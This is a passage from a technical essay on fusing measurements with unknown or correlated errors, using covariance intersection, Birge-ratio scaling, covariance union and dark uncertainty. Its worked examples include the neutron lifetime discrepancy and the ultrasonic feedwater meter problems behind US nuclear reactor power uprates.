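At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the less precise meter is zero, so it doesn't improve the estimate. This happens whenever ρ equals σ₂/σ₁, the smaller uncertainty divided by the larger. Above that value, the best weight is negative, and the combined uncertainty falls again as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.9, the two errors usually have the same sign, but the 1.0% meter's error is about twice as large. If the 1.0% meter reads higher than the 0.5% meter, both are probably too high, and the best estimate is below both readings.

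This works only if the analyst has the right correlation. Someone who assumes 0.9 will report an uncertainty of 0.368%, but the actual uncertainty is 0.70% if the correlation is 0.5 and 0.97% if the errors are uncorrelated. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, warn that assuming zero correlation, or any other single possible value, understates the error. An exception for a single quantity is to assume ρ = σ₂/σ₁, which gives the worse meter no weight. The stated uncertainty is then right whatever the true correlation is, but combining the meters gains nothing.

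### Combining measurements when the correlation is unknown

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a rule for this case, called covariance intersection. For two measurements of one quantity, the analyst chooses a number ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

x = σ²[ωx₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω)x₂/σ₂²]

If the errors were uncorrelated, the analyst would add 1/σ₁² and 1/σ₂² to get 1/σ². Covariance intersection instead takes their weighted average, 1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂², so the stated σ is never too small, whatever the correlation. Because both readings have positive weights, the true variance is largest when the correlation is 1, where it equals σ⁴[ω/σ₁ + (1 − ω)/σ₂]². The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the squared bracket is at most 1/σ². The true variance is therefore at most σ⁴/σ² = σ².

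For a single quantity, covariance intersection cannot give a smaller uncertainty than the better measurement, because 1/σ² is a weighted average of 1/σ₁² and 1/σ₂² and cannot exceed the larger of them. For meters with uncertainties of 1.0% and 0.5%, ω = ½ gives 0.632%. The best choice is ω = 0, which discards the worse meter and gives 0.5%. Graf gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Their combined variance would be ½ if their errors were uncorrelated, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

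No other weighted average can guarantee a smaller uncertainty without more information. If the true correlation might be σ₂/σ₁, even the best weights for that correlation give an uncertainty of σ₂. Averaging measurements of a single quantity therefore narrows the bound only when something is known about how their errors are related. *State Estimation* (2026) describes this pessimism as a drawback of covariance intersection, since the rule cannot use whatever independent information the measurements contain.

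Zamani and colleagues obtain narrower results by treating each estimate as a region containing the true value and intersecting these regions. The further apart the estimates are, the less their regions overlap and the smaller the combined region becomes. The method is sound for hard limits, but with statistical limits it loses coverage, as any intersection does.

Covariance intersection can still help when each source measures several quantities. In the general formula, covariance matrices replace σ₁² and σ₂². *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (Leonardos and Daniilidis, 2016) gives an example with two sources that each estimate two quantities. The first source's variances are 5 and 5, and the second's are 3 and 7, so each source's total is 10. Covariance intersection, with ω about 0.52, gives variances of 3.79 and 5.79, a total of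 9.58. The total falls because each source is more precise than the other on one of the quantities.

It does not improve on the best available figure for either quantity, since the second source alone had a variance of 3 for the first quantity, and the first source alone had a variance of 5 for the second. Leonardos and Daniilidis propose a minimax rule, which chooses the weights that minimize the total variance under the worst-case correlation. In this example it gives variances of 3 and 5, matching the better source for each quantity.

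Which rule to use depends on what the bound is for. The minimax figures hold for each quantity separately and for the total of the two variances, but not for every combination of the quantities. Suppose safety depends on the sum of the two quantities. The minimax variances, 3 and 5, come from different sources. If the errors of those sources are perfectly correlated, the variance of the sum is 3 + 5 + 2√15, or about 15.7, rather than the 8 an analyst might get by adding the two variances. Covariance intersection guarantees that the variance of the sum is no more than 9.58.

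This guarantee is the best that any weighted combination of two sources can offer when their correlation is completely unknown. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved this in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, but found that it need not hold for three or more sources. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) extended the proof to two sources that each measure only some of the quantities in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*. To get a tighter guarantee for two sources, an analyst therefore has to learn more about the errors.

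### Using partial knowledge of the correlation

The analyst may need only an upper limit on the correlation, not its exact value. Suppose good evidence shows that the errors of the 1.0% and 0.5% meters have a correlation of at most 0.3. The best weights for ρ = 0.3 are both positive, so with these weights any lower correlation makes the true uncertainty smaller, and the 0.489% in the table above is a valid upper limit. A correlation limit of 0.1 would give 0.464%. If the lowest limit the evidence supports is 0.5 or higher, the analyst should use the better meter alone.

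Split covariance intersection, another rule from Julier and Uhlmann, requires knowledge of a different kind. The analyst divides each error into a part that may be correlated with the other source to any degree and a part that is known to be uncorrelated. For one quantity, with variances sᵢ² for the possibly shared part and rᵢ² for the separate part, the combined variance is

σ² = 1/[ω/(s₁² + ωr₁²) + (1 − ω)/(s₂² + (1 − ω)r₂²)]

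The pressure gauges have separate random errors of 1.2 bar, but the operator may not know whether their calibration errors of 1.6 bar are shared. With s² = 2.56, r² = 1.44 and ω = ½, the formula gives σ² = 3.28, or an uncertainty of 1.81 bar. Gauges with a common standard, which is the worst case, give the same result. Learning that the standards are unrelated would reduce the uncertainty to 1.41 bar. Ordinary covariance intersection, which does not account for the random errors being separate, would leave it at 2 bar.

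Cros and colleagues extend the rule to errors that are shared in a known way. Their main application is a network of sensors that track a moving object. Each sensor predicts where the object will be next, and an unforeseen swerve causes related errors in all the predictions. If engineers know how large such swerves tend to be, they can use the actual covariance of this shared error and keep the worst-case treatment for older errors whose history nobody has tracked. For two estimates, Cros and colleagues prove that no weighted combination gives a smaller guaranteed bound from the same information.

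Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, studied pairs of estimates whose errors each consist of a common noise of unknown size and a separate noise. They found that knowing this structure alone does not improve the best guaranteed bound. In the two-meter example, the better meter's entire 0.5% error might be common noise, with the other meter adding further noise of its own. The covariance would then be 0.25 and the correlation 0.5, the value at which the second meter is useless. To justify a narrower bound, the analyst needs an upper limit on the size of the common noise.

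### Estimating how far errors are shared

An error budget lists every component of a measurement's uncertainty and its size. To find the correlation between two measurements, the analyst compares their budgets and marks the components they share. The example below is for the two steam meters. The last column gives the product of a component's effects on the two meters if it is shared, and zero if it is not.

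| Component | Effect on the speed meter | Effect on the pressure-drop meter | Covariance (%²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam density, from the same sensors | 0.60% | 0.30% | 0.18 |
| Reference flow at the laboratory that calibrated both | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.04 |
| Each meter's own electronics and installation | 0.77% | 0.35% | 0 |
| Total | 1.00% | 0.50% | 0.22 |

The correlation is the total covariance divided by the product of the two uncertainties, 0.22/(1.00 × 0.50), or 0.44. The best combination of the two meters then has an uncertainty of 0.499%, barely below the 0.50% of the pressure-drop meter alone. The uncertainty budget can also guide spending. Better sensors that halve the uncertainty in the density would reduce the combined uncertainty to 0.41%, but a third meter that uses the same density would reduce it very little.

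JCGM describes a way to avoid estimating such correlations. The analyst treats the shared influence, here the density, as its own input. The raw speed and pressure-drop readings then have separate errors, and the calculation automatically carries the density error through both results. This also makes the measurements conditionally independent again, provided the calculation treats every shared influence as unknown alongside the flow.

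A budget can include only the shared errors that someone has thought of, so it helps to check the budget against data. In a joint calibration, engineers compare both instruments with a more accurate reference on many occasions and calculate the correlation between their errors. They need many occasions to estimate the correlation well. If the errors are normal and ten pairs show a correlation of zero, the 95% interval for the true correlation is −0.63 to 0.63. With a hundred pairs, it narrows to about ±0.20. In one of JCGM's examples, a laboratory measures a voltage, a current and the phase angle between them in five sets of simultaneous readings, and calculates correlations ranging from −0.65 to 0.86. With only five sets, the 95% interval for the 0.86 correlation is −0.09 to 0.99.

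The choice of reference matters even more. If both gauges were calibrated against the reference standard, each will agree with it closely, and the comparison cannot reveal the standard's own error, which both gauges share. Repeated side-by-side readings have the same weakness. They show whether the errors that change between readings move together, but a fixed offset does not affect the correlation. Theory can sometimes supply what such data lack. For sensors that track a moving object, Zarei and Chhabra derive formulae that use the shared noise to update the correlation between two tracks step by step.

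Engineers can also vary the conditions deliberately, which JCGM recommends where it is feasible. Suppose they warm the room by 10 °C while the pressure being measured stays the same, and one gauge's reading rises by 1.0 bar and the other's by 0.6 bar. The gauges respond by 0.10 and 0.06 bar per degree. If the temperature in service is uncertain by 5 °C, it adds uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.3 bar to the two readings, and their covariance is 0.15 bar². For gauges with uncertainties of 2 bar each, this adds only about 0.04 to the correlation, so room temperature is not an important source of shared error.

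The same approach works for fixed errors if the engineers replace what the instruments share. They can recalibrate one gauge against an unrelated standard, calculate one flow with a density from separate sensors, or have someone else write the software for the second meter. If the result changes by more than the listed uncertainties can explain, an error is missing from the budget. One replacement that changes nothing is weaker evidence, because the old and new standards may happen to be wrong by similar amounts.

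## When measurements disagree, and when they agree too well

If two instruments measure the same quantity and their readings differ by more than the stated uncertainties can explain, at least one uncertainty budget is missing an error. Inverse-variance weighting does not detect this, so the analyst has to check separately whether the readings agree and, if they don't, decide what to do about the bound.

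### The chi-squared test and the Birge ratio

Suppose two instruments with independent errors give 100 ± 0.5 and 102 ± 0.5, where the second figure is one standard uncertainty. Their weighted average is 101 ± 0.35. To test whether n readings are consistent, the analyst calculates

χ² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²/σᵢ²

where x̄ is the weighted average. If the errors are independent and normal and the stated uncertainties are right, χ² (chi-squared) is n − 1 on average. This number is the degrees of freedom. It is one less than n because x̄ comes from the readings themselves and so lies closer to them than the true value does.

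Here χ² = (1/0.5)² + (1/0.5)² = 8, on one degree of freedom. Chance alone produces a value this large about once in 210 cases. The Birge ratio, √(χ²/(n − 1)), is 2.83, so the readings scatter nearly three times as widely as their stated uncertainties imply. Multiplying the uncertainty of the average by this ratio widens it from 0.35 to 1.0. The American physicist Raymond Birge introduced the ratio in 1932. He had started a project in 1929 to recommend a consistent set of values for the physical constants (Grégis, 2018, *Assessing accuracy in measurement*).

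Someone still has to decide how large a disagreement is too large. Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010), in *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union*, stress that without a threshold chosen for the application, there is no way to tell a fault from an unlikely but innocent event. A plant that compares two meters every day will see a χ² of 8 or more once or twice a year even if both meters are sound.

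The test also misses many real faults. Suppose one of the two instruments reads 1.0 too low, which is twice its stated uncertainty. A test that gives false alarms 5% of the time will catch this fault only 29% of the time. When the readings pass, their mean is still too low by 0.5 on average, and a 95% upper bound calculated from it falls below the true value 41% of the time.

### Responding to a disagreement

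Particle physicists often keep the average and scale up its uncertainty by the Birge ratio. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of particle properties, does this. According to *An improved statistical treatment for radioassay-based background projection incorporating part-to-part variation* (2026), the scaling is meant to allow for unreported systematic errors without judging which measurement is at fault.

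Scaling is conservative if the errors are independent, every stated uncertainty is too small by about the same factor, and there are enough readings to estimate that factor. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) objects that different laboratories can have very different systematic errors, so a single factor suits them badly. Two readings are also too few to estimate the factor. If they are equally precise, the scaled interval always runs from the lower reading to the higher one, here from 100 to 102, whatever uncertainty the laboratories stated. It contains the true value only if one instrument erred high and the other low. With independent errors this happens half the time, although an interval of one standard uncertainty either side should contain the true value 68% of the time. A Bayesian version of the method multiplies the Birge ratio by √((n − 1)/(n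 − 3)), which is 1.13 for ten readings and 1.73 for four. This multiplier has no finite value for two or three readings.

Another response is to add an unexplained variance to each result. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) explains that Thompson and Ellison named this extra component "dark uncertainty" because it becomes visible only when someone compares independent results. For example, measurements of G, the constant that sets the strength of gravity, have a standard deviation 4.2 times their typical stated uncertainty.

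The model gives each method its own fixed offset, drawn from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. The Mandel–Paule method estimates τ by raising it until

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²/(σᵢ² + τ²) = n − 1

For the two readings, this means 2/(0.25 + τ²) = 1, so τ is 1.32 and the average is again 101 ± 1.0. The result matches scaling only because the instruments are equally precise. When their precisions differ, scaling leaves the weights unchanged, but adding τ² to every variance makes the weights more equal.

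A bound that includes dark uncertainty is conservative if the methods' offsets are independent and centred on zero, and there are enough methods to estimate τ. *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸* (2025) warns that estimators of this type perform poorly on small samples. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), which combines results from three methods used in semiconductor manufacturing, treats its estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower limit because the methods may share some errors.

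Covariance union assumes less. It requires only that at least one of the estimates has an honest uncertainty, and the analyst need not know which. For a single quantity, the analyst looks for the value u with the smallest σ that satisfies both

σ² ≥ σ₁² + (u − x₁)²  and  σ² ≥ σ₂² + (u − x₂)²

Moving an estimate from x₁ to u adds an error of u − x₁, so its variance must grow by (u − x₁)². In the example, u is 101 and σ² is 0.25 + 1, which gives 101 ± 1.12. The 95% upper bound is 102.84, almost the same as the 102.82 from the higher-reading instrument alone. Scaling gives a bound of 102.65, which is too low about 10% of the time if the higher-reading instrument is the sound one.

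With several quantities, covariance union widens the uncertainty mainly in the direction of the disagreement. Bochardt and Uhlmann give the example of two sensors that place an object at (0, 0) and (4, 4), each with an uncertainty of 1 in every direction. The union places it at (2, 2), with an uncertainty of 3 along the line between the two positions and still 1 perpendicular to it.

The guarantee concerns the average squared error, so it does not exactly determine the coverage of a 95% bound. An analyst who needs only an upper bound can instead take the higher of the two separate 95% bounds. The higher bound fails only when both bounds fail, so it keeps 95% coverage if either instrument is sound. Both methods give up the narrowing that the second instrument was supposed to provide, and neither helps if both instruments are wrong.

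The last option is to publish no combined value until someone finds the cause. This is conservative only if the bound used in the meantime covers both results. An operator who declines to average the readings but keeps using the lower one gains no protection. Finding the cause can take years, but it allows a correction instead of a wider bound. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) describes several radioactive half-lives from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that disagreed with other laboratories' values for years because a ring for positioning samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years. Cross-checks have similarly exposed faulty flow meters at nuclear plants.

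Measurements sometimes disagree because the quantities being measured differ. *An improved statistical treatment* considers physicists who measure the radioactivity of supposedly identical parts. If their radioactivity varies from part to part, treating the variation as measurement error and taking a weighted average systematically underestimates the total.

### The neutron lifetime

A neutron outside an atomic nucleus decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after about 15 minutes on average. In the bottle method, physicists trap very slow neutrons and count how many are left after a given time. In the beam method, they send neutrons through a measured volume and count the protons or electrons that decays produce there. The most obvious faults would push the results apart, because losing neutrons at the bottle's walls makes the lifetime seem too short, while missing some protons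 in a beam experiment makes it seem too long.

*Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (Silagadze, 2026) gives average neutron lifetimes of 878.4 ± 0.5 seconds from bottle experiments and 888.0 ± 2.0 seconds from beam experiments. The gap of 9.6 seconds is 4.6 times its standard uncertainty. The table applies each rule to these two averages. The last column assumes that the beam average and its uncertainty are right.

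| Rule | Combined value (s) | 95% upper bound (s) | Chance the bound is too low if the beam is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 879.0 ± 0.5 | 879.8 | over 99.9% |
| Scaled by the Birge ratio | 879.0 ± 2.3 | 882.7 | 99.6% |
| Dark uncertainty | 883.0 ± 4.8 | 890.9 | 7% |
| Covariance union | 883.4 ± 5.0 | 891.7 | 3% |

Scaling performs badly here because it leaves the bottle average with sixteen times the weight of the beam average. The interval widens but stays centred near the bottle result, so the bound is safe only if the more precise method is also correct.

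The Particle Data Group bases its recommended value on eight bottle experiments instead of combining the two methods. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) gives that value as 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds. An upper bound from that value alone would be 879.0 seconds, but using it requires assuming that the beam average is wrong or measures something else.

Recent evidence favours the bottle measurements. At the end of 2024, a group at J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator laboratory, released a beam result from counting electrons instead of protons. *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (2025) gives it as 877.2 seconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 1.7 and a systematic uncertainty of about 4. This agrees with the bottle results but is only 2.3 standard uncertainties from the earlier beam results, so it is too imprecise to settle the matter. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* infers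 a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from the amount of helium left by the early universe, which also fits the bottle results better but is even less precise.

Theory gives a tighter check, since the standard model of particle physics predicts the neutron's lifetime from another measurable property, its axial coupling. *Bulk viscosity from neutron decays to dark baryons in neutron star matter* (2025) reports that the prediction agrees well with the bottle value when only measurements of the coupling made since 2002 are used. Leaving out the earlier measurements is a choice, and the prediction would not apply if neutrons had an unknown way of decaying.

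In 2018, Fornal and Grinstein proposed that some neutrons decay into undetected particles. If about 1% did, bottle experiments would measure the full rate of loss, while beam experiments would measure only the decays that produce protons. Both results could then be right, and averaging them would be a mistake. The bottle value agrees too closely with the standard-model prediction to allow a 1% effect, although rarer decays of this kind remain possible.

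None of this evidence identifies a fault in the proton-counting experiments. One suspected problem was hydrogen gas in the proton trap. A proton that takes an electron from a hydrogen molecule becomes a neutral atom and can escape uncounted, which would make the lifetime look too long. The NIST team searched its data for the charged molecules this would leave behind, and EIN Presswire's *Spotlight* reports that the effect on the lifetime was negligible. Silagadze writes that a later analysis refuted specific criticisms of the earlier beam experiments.

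Physicists are therefore planning experiments whose errors should differ from those of both methods. *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* proposes sending a pulsed beam through superfluid helium, with a target precision of 0.1%. *A perfect crystal neutron loop cavity* (2026) proposes storing neutrons about 100,000 times more energetic than those in ordinary bottles. Until someone explains the gap, an upper bound has to stay near 891 seconds to hold whichever method is right.

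### How often stated uncertainties prove too small

Disagreements like this are common in the history of physics. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements of constants such as the speed of light with later values. They counted a later value as a surprise if it lay more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. If the old uncertainties had been right and the later values close to exact, about 2% would have been surprises. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that the actual proportion ranged from about 10% to 40%.

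Errors in the new values account for some of this. If they were as large as the stated errors in the old values, 10% would be surprises even if the stated uncertainties were correct. This could explain the lower end of the range but not the upper end, and the later measurements were often more precise. Henrion and Fischhoff concluded that physicists consistently underestimate their errors, and compared this to the overconfidence psychologists find in other judgements. One of their examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which turned out 15 years later to be wrong by three standard deviations because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

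Bailey later analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Disagreements of five standard uncertainties were up to 100,000 times more frequent than a normal distribution predicts. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a distribution with longer tails that fits past physical and environmental measurements better. It puts about 25% of errors beyond two stated standard uncertainties, compared with 5% for a normal distribution. These longer tails most affect the reliability of bounds with very high stated coverage.

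Grégis asks whether stated uncertainties should favour safety over precision. The physicists who recommend values for physical constants have largely accepted that some values will prove wrong and relied on later work to correct them. An engineer setting the pressure limit for a vessel cannot wait for that correction, so has more reason to choose the wider uncertainty.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

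χ² depends only on the differences between readings. If an error adds 10 to both instruments in the first example, they read 110 and 112, and χ² is still 8. A consistency test cannot detect an error that all the methods share, however large the error is and however many methods there are.

Shared errors can make measurements agree more closely than their stated uncertainties predict. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected value of χ² falls from n − 1 to (n − 1)(1 − ρ), because the shared part cancels when the analyst subtracts the average. Ten readings with a correlation of 0.8 give a χ² of about 1.8 instead of 9, and a Birge ratio of about 0.45. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) counts a ratio below 1 as a form of inconsistency too. Overstated uncertainties also lower the ratio, but they are harmless to a bound. Because a low ratio can have either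 cause, an analyst should never use it to narrow the bound.

Henrion and Fischhoff report misleading agreement among measurements of a constant that describes how far the laws of physics differ between particles and mirror-image antiparticles. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate measurements after 1973 consistently differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations. Nothing in the experimental procedures explained the change.

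Results can also agree because the analysts know what answer to expect. A physicist whose result looks wrong searches for mistakes, and is likely to stop once it looks right. Each correction may be justified, but when the search stops depends on the answer. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value about 17 kilometres per second below the modern one, and historians have suggested this sort of bandwagon effect as an explanation.

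A simple model shows how this affects a bound. Suppose the true value is 102, the accepted value is 100, and nine laboratories make independent measurements, each with a standard uncertainty of 1. Each laboratory's choice of corrections moves its result halfway towards the accepted value. The average of the published results is then about 101, with a stated uncertainty of 0.33, and the 95% upper bound is too low more than 99% of the time. The results also appear unusually consistent, because the average χ² is 2 instead of the expected 8.

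Blind analysis hides the answer until the analysts have settled their method, so they can't favour corrections that bring their result closer to an earlier one. Stephan Schlamminger of NIST used it when he repeated a 2007 French measurement of the gravitational constant, G. He asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from some of the measured masses, according to SciTechDaily's *The Most Elusive Number in Physics Just Got Even More Mysterious*. Schlamminger could check the apparatus and make corrections, but he could not tell whether a correction brought his result closer to the French one. In 2022 he nearly opened the envelope containing the number, but stopped when he realised he had missed a correction for air pressure.

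Schlamminger opened the envelope in July 2024. The result, published after two more years of analysis, was 0.0235% below the French value, a large gap for measurements of this kind. An analyst who knew the French value throughout might have kept looking for corrections until the gap closed. If the two results had matched, blinding would have made the match stronger evidence, because Schlamminger could not have steered his result towards the French value. Blinding would not have ruled out an error common to both experiments, and it could not prevent bias in any corrections made after he opened the envelope.

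## Reactor power: recovering a two per cent margin

A nuclear plant's licence limits the reactor's thermal power, the rate at which its core produces heat. Operators rely on a single measured figure each day to stay within this limit. For decades, US safety analyses had to assume that the reactor was running 2% above the limit, in case the measured figure was too low. Since 2000, plants have been able to recover part of this 2% by showing that they measure power more accurately.

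### From feedwater to thermal power

Operators calculate thermal power from a heat balance. Feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam, arrives as hot liquid and leaves carrying the reactor's heat. Apart from some smaller flows and losses,

P = m(h₂ − h₁)

where m is the mass of feedwater flowing per second, h₁ is the heat content of each kilogram as it arrives, and h₂ is its heat content as steam. The feedwater's temperature determines h₁, and an error of 1 °C there changes the calculated power by roughly a quarter of a per cent. A 1% error in the flow changes it by about 1%. According to the NRC, the flow usually accounts for about 80% or more of the uncertainty in thermal power.

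Most plants have traditionally measured the flow with a venturi, a section of pipe with a narrow throat. Water speeds up in the throat and its pressure drops by an amount proportional to the square of its speed. Corrosion deposits can foul the throat and increase the pressure drop, so the venturi reads too high. The calculated power is then too high, so the operators unknowingly run the reactor below its limit, which is safe but wastes output.

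Neutron detectors give a continuous reading of power and can trigger an automatic shutdown. They drift, so operators regularly adjust them to match the heat balance. The detectors use a different physical principle from the flow meter, but this adjustment gives them the same error. If the flow meter reads 1% low, the heat balance and the newly adjusted detectors will both show about 1% too little power.

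### Where the 2% came from

The 2% comes from a 1974 US regulation, Appendix K to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It governs calculations of whether emergency cooling would protect the fuel if a broken pipe drained the reactor's coolant. A plant that followed Appendix K had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of licensed power before the accident.

The NRC later looked for the origin of the margin and found no record of why 2% was chosen. *Final Rule* (Travers, 2000), which asked the NRC's commissioners to approve a change, describes this history. The 1974 rule said the margin allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that it also covered something else, but a 1973 draft mentioned only instrumentation error. The Commission concluded that the margin had been solely for errors in measuring power.

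This conclusion mattered because a margin fixed by rule may cover errors that nobody has listed. The Commission asked the public whether the 2% should cover any other uncertainty. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, and Caldon, a maker of flow meters, commented on the question but named none. Both had an interest in the change, so their comments are weak evidence that there was none.

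A better argument was that Appendix K contains much larger safety margins elsewhere. For example, it adds 20% to a standard estimate of the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. Experiments suggest that its cautious assumptions raise the predicted peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. A 1% change in reactor power changes that temperature by only about 15 °F (8 °C). Even if the 2% had covered some forgotten error, losing part of it would have had a small effect.

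However, the Commission would not let plants use these other margins to make up for poor measurement. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggested that a plant whose power uncertainty exceeded 2% could use the margins to cover the excess. The Commission replied that such a plant should correct the problem, perhaps running at reduced power in the meantime, or replace the whole Appendix K analysis with a realistic one.

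The NRC published the new rule in June 2000. A plant could assume any power from 100% to 102% of its licensed limit, provided it showed that the figure accounted for instrument error. Raising the limit still required a licence amendment.

The NRC gives the example of a plant with a licensed power of 3,500 MW. The uncertainty in its power measurement is 2%, or 70 MW, so its safety analysis assumes 3,570 MW. If the plant reduces the uncertainty to 0.6%, or 21 MW, it can keep the same analysis and ask for a new limit of 3,570 − 21 = 3,549 MW. The gain is 49 MW, or 1.4%. Engineers call this a measurement uncertainty recapture uprate.

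Suppose 2% and 0.6% are both 95% intervals and the errors are normal. When the operators' figure is exactly at the licensed limit, the chance that true power exceeds 3,570 MW is 2.5% both before and after the uprate. But if the uncertainty is really still 2%, the chance at the new limit is about 28%.

The reactor also produces more heat after a justified uprate. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that a lower chance of exceeding the analysed power would make plants safer. The Commission disagreed because plants that used the new rule to raise their power might slightly reduce their overall safety margin.

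### A better instrument or more instruments

Comanche Peak in Texas was the first plant to recover part of the margin. In 1999, before the rule changed, the NRC exempted it from the 2% requirement and allowed its Unit 2 to raise its power by 1%. The plant had installed Caldon's Leading Edge Flowmeter, which times ultrasonic pulses along several parallel paths through the water. Many other plants have since obtained uprates with meters of this kind.

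These uprates came almost entirely from replacing a measurement with a better one, rather than from combining the two. If a venturi has an uncertainty of 2% and an ultrasonic meter 0.6%, with uncorrelated errors, inverse-variance weighting gives a combined uncertainty of 0.57%. Including the venturi reduces the uncertainty by only 0.03 percentage points.

Some plants use the ultrasonic meter to correct the venturi and then calculate power from the corrected reading. The correction copies any error in the ultrasonic meter into the venturi reading, so the two will agree whether or not they are right. This method therefore does not combine independent measurements either.

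Averaging more venturis would be a poor substitute for a better meter. To reduce the uncertainty from 2% to 0.6%, a plant would need 12 equally good venturis with uncorrelated errors. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the uncertainty of the average could not fall below 0.63%, however many venturis the plant used.

Some correlation is likely if one laboratory calibrates all the meters. Caldon's *Non-Proprietary Information Package for Seabrook/NRC Meeting* (2005) describes tests in which a laboratory calibrated venturis and ultrasonic meters together in the same pipe. Any bias in the laboratory's flow measurement would affect both types equally and in the same direction. Caldon put the limit on this bias at 0.15%.

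### Byron and Braidwood

Byron and Braidwood are nuclear plants in Illinois with two reactors each. In 1999 they installed CROSSFLOW, another make of ultrasonic meter, to correct their venturis. According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), the plants used the meters to recover output lost to inaccurate venturis and did not ask for a higher licensed limit, so they kept the full 2% margin in their safety analyses. This use of the meters, known as power recovery, did not need a licence amendment, and the NRC had not specifically reviewed it.

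Suppose the venturi indicates a flow of 100 units and the ultrasonic meter 98.5. If the ultrasonic meter is right, fouling has made the venturi read about 1.5% high. The operators can multiply the venturi's reading by 0.985 and raise the reactor's power by about 1.5% to reach the licensed limit. But if the venturi is right and the ultrasonic meter reads 1.5% low, the same correction takes the reactor about 1.5% over the limit.

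In late 2002, the NRC learned of questions about the accuracy of the meters. At Byron 1, a main pipe called a header supplied four feedwater lines, each with an ultrasonic meter. During tests in 2003, engineers also took ultrasonic measurements on the header. The flow in the header should equal the sum of the flows in the four lines, but the measured header flow differed from the measured sum by more than the expected scatter, and some of the signals looked abnormal.

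The meters' vendor wrote to Byron about the discrepancies on 28 August 2003. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003) records what the plants found over the next few days.

| Reactor | Evidence | Potential power above the licensed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Byron 1 | Header and line measurements disagreed, with abnormal signals | About 1.5% |
| Byron 2 | Similar abnormal signals on one of the four lines | About 0.6% |
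| Braidwood 2 | Noise in the signals on two of the four lines | Up to 0.8% |
| Braidwood 1 | Header and line measurements gave acceptable results | None identified at the time |

The operators reduced power at the first three reactors. Both Byron reactors went back to uncorrected venturi readings, and Braidwood 2 did the same on its two affected lines.

The header comparison worked because five meters measured four independent flows, so one reading could be checked against the others. Suppose each meter has a 95% interval of ±0.5% and the four lines carry equal flows. If the errors are uncorrelated, the sum of the lines has an interval of ±0.25%, and the difference between the header and the sum has an interval of ±0.56%. A difference of 1.5% would be more than five times its standard uncertainty. Reconciling the five readings by least squares without first testing this difference would have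 spread the error among the meters and produced a narrower interval.

The same comparison would miss an error that made all five meters read low by the same percentage, because the flows would still add up. The comparison raised no concern at Braidwood 1 in August 2003, but the plant later took those meters out of service too. The evidence at Byron 2 and Braidwood 2 came from the signals themselves.

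Byron's licence allowed 3,586.6 MW, so a 1.5% excess would have been about 54 MW. This would have used three quarters of the 2% margin but left the reactor within its safety analysis. If a plant had already used a CROSSFLOW meter to reduce its margin to 0.5%, the same fault would have put it about 1% above the power assumed in its safety analysis.

### Why the NRC suspended its approval

The NRC approved the CROSSFLOW design in March 2000 as capable of measuring flow to within 0.5% or better, depending on the installation. By early 2004, 30 US reactors used it, 17 for power recovery and 13 for uprates. A design fault or a false assumption in the calibration could therefore have affected many reactors at once.

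The NRC (2007) reported that some plants had exceeded their licensed power by up to a few per cent since 2002 because their ultrasonic meters were less accurate than the vendor claimed. It re-examined both makes in use. In 2006 it found Caldon's meters sound, subject to one minor check, and in September 2007 it suspended its approval of the other make, CROSSFLOW, for new uses.

The NRC's main objection was that CROSSFLOW had been approved on the assumption that a laboratory calibration would remain valid in a plant, without a further calibration there, a complete evaluation of the uncertainty or a link to a national standard. Calibrating the meter in the plant would make that assumption unnecessary, but the evaluation of the uncertainty could still be incomplete and the link to a national standard could still be missing.

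The other weaknesses made errors harder to detect or limit. The NRC doubted that users could identify and remove the effects of acoustic noise. Nobody had to check the meters regularly against a traceable instrument, and the approval did not define the flows and pipe layouts for which a calibration was valid. The documents also did not adequately describe how engineers installed and calibrated the meters.

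Caldon's work on venturis shows how a good laboratory calibration can mislead. The laboratory used water at about 38 °C, while feedwater is at about 221 to 232 °C. Hotter water is less viscous, which changes how it flows along the pipe wall. Bends upstream can also make the water swirl, and small vortices in a venturi can change its reading by 1% or more in either direction. Caldon was CROSSFLOW's only competitor in US plants, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty of calibration. But in tests of its own meters, Caldon also found that the water swirled more in the plant than in the laboratory, even though the laboratory had copied the plant's pipework.

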